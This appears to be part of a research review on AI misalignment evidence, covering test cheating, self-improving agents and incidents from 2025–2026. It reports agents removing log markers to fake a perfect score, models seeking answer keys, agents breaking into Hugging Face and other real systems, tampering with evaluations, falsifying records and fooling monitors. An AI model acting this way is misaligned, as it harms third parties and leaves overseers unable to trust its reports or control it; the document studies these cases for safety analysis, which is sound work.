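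Tests also count only detected cheating. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. It found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. If the measured rate falls from 4% to 1% in a future model, that model may be cheating less or hiding it better, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

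A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. MIRI's comparison with a candidate for office who knows he is being watched therefore also applies to tests for cheating.

All these experiments depended on someone being able to check the true outcome. Gao and colleagues had the gold model, Pan and colleagues could look up how long the stranded car had waited, and Gray Swan's staff can see that a file is missing. If a superhuman system produces a research programme or a military strategy that no person can evaluate, people may have only a proxy score to judge it by. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising long after the true score began to fall.

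## Evidence from AI systems that improve themselves or build their successors

In the experiments on flawed objectives, people designed the training and judged the results. AI systems now do some of this work for themselves and their successors. There are theoretical reasons to fear that their goals could change in the process, but theory can't show whether this has happened.

### Four kinds of self-modification

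People use the term for four quite different things, all of which exist in some form:

- *Changing memory or prompts.* An agent saves notes about past tasks and reads them before the next one. Its weights stay the same, so deleting the notes undoes the change. In the systems that researchers have tested, agents save notes without asking anyone.
- *Rewriting the surrounding code.* An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model tools and decides when to call it. Some agents can edit this software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several, including one that rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job. An automatic test usually decides which changes to keep.
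- *Updating weights.* In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model alternates between inventing programming exercises and solving them, and a training procedure adjusts its weights according to the results. People write and start the procedure but don't approve each exercise.
- *Helping to train the next model.* At AI companies, agents write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

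A network's weights store what it learned in training, so only the last two can alter a goal it learned that way. The first two can still change behaviour a great deal, because the same model acts differently with different instructions or tools.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems without very restrictive assumptions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps:

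1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement to its code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

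After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

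The gains carried over to tests that the researchers had not used to select agents, and to a different language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

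Most of the useful changes were ones a good programmer might make to their own tools, such as letting the agents edit single lines instead of overwriting whole files, or having them make several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents couldn't change the rules for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but the tests measured only programming. The main experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can improve its own software, but it provides almost no evidence about whether goals survive self-modification.

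### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a problem more closely related to safety. Claude sometimes pretended to use a tool. Instead of running a program's tests, it would write an imaginary command and imaginary results in which every test passed. The researchers wanted the system to evolve agents that no longer did this.

To detect fake tool calls, the researchers had each agent's software put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score one point for avoiding imitations and another for using real tools every time.

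Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting claims about tools that the model hadn't used. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer find the imitations that the model was still producing.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code. Hiding the code evidently doesn't prevent the cheating. The cheating also doesn't require any intention to cheat. The agent replaced the markers with a tidier log format, which may have been an innocent change, but a process that selects for the score will favour such a change whatever the reason for it.

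This was reward hacking, not goal drift, because the objective stayed the same and the agent exploited a flaw in it. But it shows how an automatic gate can fail, since a gate that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the partial solution and kept the fake one.

Later versions can also inherit a flaw. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both another agent and its own method of making revisions. When some tasks involved self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on tasks without such certificates. This is probably because those tasks didn't penalise insecure code, so nothing favoured removing the instruction.

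### Self-improvement that weakens safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined whether self-improvement had side effects on safety in agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the steps an agent follows in a task). The paper calls harmful side effects "misevolution".

The researchers also tested models that had updated their own weights by training on exercises or environments they had made themselves. All of these models became less safe, and this did not require harmful exercises. Safety declined gradually in the two models tracked over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. An agent that operates a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

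Shao and colleagues describe this last case as "catastrophic forgetting", in which networks lose old abilities as they learn new ones. On that reading, the agent lost a habit of refusing rather than acquiring a new goal. Several of the self-trained models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so the results may not apply to models with thorough safety training.

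Agents with frozen weights also changed. The researchers asked the agents for harmful code before and after the agents had improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks, then tried adding a short cautionary instruction.

| What the agent changed | Result | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
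| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result has a simple explanation that doesn't involve goals. The improved workflow made three attempts at each task and tended to choose the most detailed one, so a refusal would be chosen only if all three attempts were refusals. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, that would happen 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers observed. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match may be partly luck. The model could have been just as inclined to refuse as before, with the workflow discarding most of its refusals.

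In the memory experiment, the agent had written itself lessons from three rounds of programming work. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, so the agent often stopped refusing without carrying out the request. The instruction to treat its memories as references and not as rules undid part of the damage. Deleting the memories would presumably undo all of it, because the weights hadn't changed.

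A different memory test comes closer to a change of goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent had a history of past actions and feedback on them. In one, a medical agent had received good feedback for reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Leading models of the time made such choices in more than 60% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved well until about the sixtieth conversation, then began to give refunds too freely. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

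In effect, these agents had adopted good ratings as a proxy objective, without any change to their weights. But the researchers had written the 40 histories so that a bad habit looked successful, and they tested the customer-service agent on only ten questions at a time. The tests show that a misleading memory can redirect an agent, but they do not measure how often agents' real memories are misleading.

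The results on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models and 25 test cases, agents that built a tool and later reused it acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, because of a security hole in the tool or a missing check. This measures how careless the agents were, not whether self-improvement had made them worse. The researchers also offered agents popular programs to which they had added malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them, but 69% when instructed to assess their safety first, so it could often recognise the danger but usually didn't look for it unprompted.

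### Two indexes of drift

It would be useful to have a single number for how far a system's goals have moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a "Goal Drift Index" for this purpose. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer 189 problems in programming, mathematics and general truthfulness, and revise its answers for up to 20 cycles with feedback. No weights changed, so this was a mild form of self-improvement. The index compares a new answer with the model's first one:

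index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The drift index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in each subject, below the researchers' threshold of 0.44 for serious drift.

Despite its name, the index measures changes in meaning, distribution, format and vocabulary, not changes in goals. Suppose a model corrects a wrong answer and explains the correction at length. If meaning and distribution each change by 0.3, format by 1 and vocabulary by 0.4, the index is 0.46, which would count as serious drift. Deleting the word "not" from a safety warning would hardly change the index. The index does, however, compare each version with the original rather than the previous one, as any check on drift should.

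The experiment is also weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The procedure stopped whenever the index passed its threshold, which helped keep the averages low. Sahoo and colleagues assumed that models without the safeguards would drift more, but didn't test any. They also give two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%. Their count of broken rules is more informative about safety than the index. They found none in programming or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications.

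Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, argues that teams of agents gradually get worse over long periods of use even if nobody changes their weights. Using 847 simulated workflows, Rath projects that success on tasks falls from 87.3% to 50.6% and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures follow from assumptions about how agents behave and were not observed in real agents.

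Rath's proposed mechanism is still plausible. An agent's past output becomes part of what it reads next, so one long-winded reply can encourage another. Rath's stability index combines 12 measures, including the length of replies and the order in which agents use tools. Like SAHOO, it could register a large change in an agent whose goal had not changed.

None of these experiments clearly shows an AI replacing one lasting goal with another. They do show AIs performing better, refusing fewer harmful requests, picking up bad habits from feedback and, in the case of the markers, exploiting a flawed measure. The drop in refusals matters whatever its cause, because a system that no longer refuses harmful requests is dangerous even if its goals haven't changed.

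### How much AI contributes to building AI

The research systems above are small. The most powerful models come from companies, and outsiders depend on what those companies let them see.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the uncertainty:

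| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Trend in an index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase when the company's speed doubled. On a simple reading, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

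Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other evidence depends on strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) calculated in a note for METR that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

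Outsiders have also disputed Anthropic's account of its progress. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey of how people used the model. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated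 progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

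The 46% figure applies only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not to all research. At that rate, agents would also rarely finish long projects without help. If a project required five such tasks in a row and each had an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish it alone about 2% of the time.

### The companies' plans and what people still decide

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

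Anthropic has said Claude increasingly helps develop newer versions of itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called on the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that Amodei published this call while METR was still studying how much faster the company had become.

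At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to deploy. These decisions give them a great deal of control over what a new model is for. But a specification also includes many lower-level details, such as the exercises a model practises on and the code that grades its answers. If agents write these parts, people may approve the whole without understanding each piece. A team that has to review eight times as much code in the same time has an eighth of the time for each line, unless it uses AI for the review.

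### Whether automation leaves enough time to correct errors

Amodei's reason for slowing down was to let safety measures catch up. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and needs four months to discover a serious flaw in the current one. It can correct the flaw before the next model inherits it. If AI shortens the time between models to three months and discovery still takes four, the successor will already have the flaw when someone finds it, and may have helped to build the model after it.

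OpenAI argues that automated research could also help to solve alignment, since an automated AI researcher can do safety research too. The risk depends on how fast a company checks its systems relative to how fast it builds them. If AI doubles the speed of building but also cuts the time needed to discover a flaw from four months to two, the company is no worse off than before. If AI cuts that time to one month, the company is safer.

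There are reasons to expect checking to lag. METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Some safety work is well specified, such as running a standard set of tests for cheating. But there is no answer key for questions such as whether a model behaves well only when it is being watched, so AI can't practise on them in the same way. OpenAI's agents are good at checking training runs, but a run can go smoothly and still produce a model with the wrong goal.

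The experiment with the log markers partly supports both sides. Automated search found a partial fix for a real fault in the model, which is what developers hope for on a larger scale. It also found a fake fix that scored higher. The researchers could tell the difference because they understood the problem and could examine a short code change. People may not be able to do this when the proposed fix is a new alignment method that took a team of agents months to develop.

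Automated checkers might also share the faults of what they check. If the same model writes a training program and reviews it, one misconception can get through both stages. Companies can reduce this risk by having a different model do the review, or a much older version, as Christiano suggested. They also have to choose to use their agents for safety work. Automated researchers could work on alignment, as OpenAI argues, but companies competing on capabilities have a strong incentive to use them for something else.

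### What would have to be measured

Researchers would need to follow systems over many generations to settle the dispute. Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of systems that revise their own methods of improvement focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene. They propose making two copies of a system at the same point and giving them equal budgets, with one copy using the revised method of improvement and the other keeping the old one. Researchers can then compare the copies' descendants to see what the revision itself changed.

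Researchers should test both lines with tests that the systems cannot alter, and compare every generation with the original. The tests should include situations in which a high score conflicts with the intended goal, because a model can change its style without changing its goal, or the reverse. For agents with memories, researchers could repeat the tests without them to find out whether a change was in the memories or in the weights.

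Researchers could run a more direct experiment by planting a known flaw in an early generation and measuring how long people take to find it, how many successors inherit it, and whether it returns after they correct it. They would repeat this at different speeds of development, with and without AI to help the checkers. If checkers with AI help still found the flaw before the next generation was built, even as development sped up, the developers' case would be much stronger. If they took about as long as before to find it, the critics would be right about the danger of speed.

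Such an experiment needs many separate lines of descent. If ten lines all keep their safety constraints, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred lines and no failures, the limit is about 3%. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so a hundred runs of a system that size would be expensive but possible. Nobody can afford to train a hundred separate lines of the largest models, so researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. The capability side of the comparison is becoming difficult too, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

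## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their developers intended

Incidents can reveal flaws that researchers did not think to test for. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, and most of the documentation comes from the companies whose models misbehaved.

Failures like these have four kinds of cause: a misspecified objective, a badly learned goal, a mistaken belief about the situation, and a faulty setup. These can occur together. A painter who misreads a house number and paints the wrong house has acted on a mistaken belief, but if the client wrote down the wrong address, the setup was faulty.

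### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The company's written principles discouraged flattery, but the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and several others had each looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

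A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 4, while users give the candid answer 5 and the flattering answer 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5. If the main signal has only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.2, even though the main signal and the users still give each answer the same points.

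The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, its other test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a brief error could reach many people. The error was easy to correct because the company still had the old version and the chatbot could not prevent the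 switch.

Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". This is better classified as misspecification than as a badly learned goal, because flattery probably scored well on the revised mixture of rewards. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The written principles were also part of the specification, but they conflicted with the rewards, which had more influence on what the model learned.

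### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was instructed to obtain a secret text, the "flag", only by using one particular weakness in a piece of software. It was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

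Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to ask each other for help, which was against the rules. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied some private data and code.

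#### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring program worked. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they had read that the program would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% seemed to want mainly to understand the scoring program, and about 30% to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

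OpenAI's version of the exercise did not include the check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so days of hacking did not raise the scores.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

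Many agents also collected passwords and access without a specific use for them, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. They were less attached to their own survival, and some agreed to experiments that might end their run or make them fail their own task so that other agents could learn from the result. This is compatible with Bostrom's remark that software may have more reason to preserve its goal than itself. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate with other agents, and the habit may have carried over to a setting where it was unwelcome.

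#### How people noticed and stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. By the time it locked out the last of the agents on 13 July, most had already stopped, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not yet connect it with OpenAI.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet. In late June, a security alert led staff to the board again, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it found and resumed testing on 7 July, but its security leaders had not understood that the agents were communicating. The company could have switched the agents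 off at any time but did not know it needed to, which is the problem Wiener described in 1960.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate episode finally led to a shutdown. Agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI also found that, from 9 July, agents had tampered with the hacking exercises. They replaced a stored copy of trusted test software with their own version to try to complete their task, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test had used the replacement. Tampering with evaluations is worrying because companies use them to decide whether a model is safe.

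OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluations and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, twelve days after the agents had regained internet access. By 23 July, it had reported that all use of the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Six days later, it found and stopped another version it had overlooked.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not using it on these evaluations. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has had the chance to improve its monitors with this incident in mind.

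#### Which kind of failure it was

All four causes contributed. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that helped produce the model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour, which is a case of misspecification. The agents were also mistaken about the scoring, and people had given them impossible tasks with no reward for stopping.

These causes explain why the agents tried to cheat, but they don't fully explain why agents broke into another company's computers after noting that this was out of bounds. The most likely reason is that training on flawed rewards had taught the model the wrong goal, which was to pursue a passing score even where its instructions forbade the means and no reward was available. The goal was stronger in some settings than in others. When OpenAI later ran the exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software,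 attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

### Claude models that attacked real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found in 141,006 evaluation runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

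All four incidents occurred in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. Its instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
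|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
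| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents while they were happening. When the company tried to notify the first three organisations, it could reach only two, and neither had detected the intrusion. The public library where Mythos 5 had published its code automatically removed the code after about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the earliest incident dated from January.

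#### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

In September Anthropic withdrew the first conclusion and weakened the second. It had restarted the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the target was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that the target was real. The internal model continued its attack in most reruns, so it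 may originally have stopped by chance.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify what they were doing. For example, Mythos 5 decided that the environment must be staged partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, even though that was the correct year. The false information the models had been given therefore does not fully explain their actions, since they also dismissed evidence that contradicted it.

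The configuration error made all these incidents possible, so each is classified partly as faulty setup. Mistaken belief fits the internal model best. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but was wrong about having permission to attack it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's mistaken belief seems to have resulted partly from its determination to finish the task, which suggests that training had taught it to give too little weight to other people's interests. This case is closer to a badly learned goal, although Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. Anthropic also found no single cause in the training.

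In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions against real targets.

Anthropic also tested the records with new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning. The monitors would have caught the other cases tested, but they missed the one with Mythos 5 because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

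### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports often called these agents "rogue", and several writers objected. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises journalists on how to avoid making machines sound more human than they are. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, compares the agents to a navigation system that sends a car through a park because nobody told it to stay on the road.

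The critics are right that people bear responsibility, because people chose to run these tests without the usual safeguards, gave agents impossible tasks and failed to check an internet connection. The records contain no evidence that any agent hated people or wanted freedom for its own sake.

Trent's comparison fits GPT-4o well, and Opus 4.7 to some extent. It fits the Hugging Face case badly, because OpenAI had told its agents which method to use and had put technical barriers in their way. Higgins similarly argues that OpenAI did not appear to have restricted the agents that entered government databases in incidents it disclosed in September. Even if that is true, OpenAI had restricted the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

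Others see an early form of the failure they have long feared. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last such warning. People can hold this view without believing that the agents rebelled. In the argument for catastrophe, a system causes harm by pursuing a flawed objective and acquires resources because they help it achieve that objective. The agents at Hugging Face did both on a small scale. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra, rejects the word "rogue" but still considers the systems a risk.

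The resemblance is weaker at the last step, where people lose control and cannot regain it. OpenAI and Hugging Face ended the episode by ordinary means, such as cancelling passwords and shutting down programs, and neither company reported that agents fought the shutdown. But agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people, but a false record would also mislead a human reader.

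These systems were not superhuman in every respect either. The OpenAI agents found previously unknown security flaws, which is difficult even for experts, but they also misunderstood how they were being scored and interfered with each other. The Claude models used only basic techniques in the first three incidents. A more capable system might have realised that the attack was pointless and left Hugging Face alone. But if it had a reason to attack, it might have avoided overloading a service or triggering an alert.

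### How much the records can show

The only evidence of the agents' motives is what they did and what they wrote while doing it, and models do not always write down what influences them. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their inquiry mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July and could redact their report. They could not question the main model involved. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The figures of 60% and 30% for the agents' motives come from this analysis,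 which the investigators had no time to check closely.

The known incidents are also not a random sample. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta then disclosed a similar case. Any incidents at companies that haven't searched their records, or haven't published what they found, are missing. In tests by the British government's AISI, models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, and OpenAI says two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another AISI test, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain that case.

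It is therefore hard to say how common such behaviour is. The first three Claude incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably offered no similar opportunity. At OpenAI, 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Standard tests of how often single agents cheat would not measure this group behaviour. Both figures come from hacking exercises with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks that the behaviour it found is unlikely in ordinary use.

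## Surveys and probability estimates

No AI system has permanently taken control from people, so nobody can calculate the likelihood from past cases. Researchers have instead surveyed experts, and a few writers have estimated the probability of each step towards a catastrophe and multiplied the results.

### What AI researchers think of Russell's argument

In a survey of people who publish AI research, the research group AI Impacts presented Russell's version of the misspecification argument. It quoted his point about omitted variables and his claims that an AI's objective may not match human values and that a sufficiently capable system will try to survive and acquire resources. It then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Respondents also rated how hard the problem is and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

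AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew 738 responses from about 4,271 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered six publication venues and offered a $50 reward. It drew 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, and in 2023 about 1,300 answered those on Russell's argument.

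| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 27% | 31% |

In both rounds, more than half of the respondents considered the problem at least very important, but fewer put it in the top category in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers had rated it less important and less difficult in 2016. Most respondents did not think it was more valuable to work on than other problems, perhaps because they expected it could wait.

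The question combines several claims, so someone who agrees that objectives leave things out but doubts that AI will seek resources can give only one answer. Many respondents may have been in this position. The 2023 survey asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. In a list of eleven worrying scenarios, false information came first for extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh.

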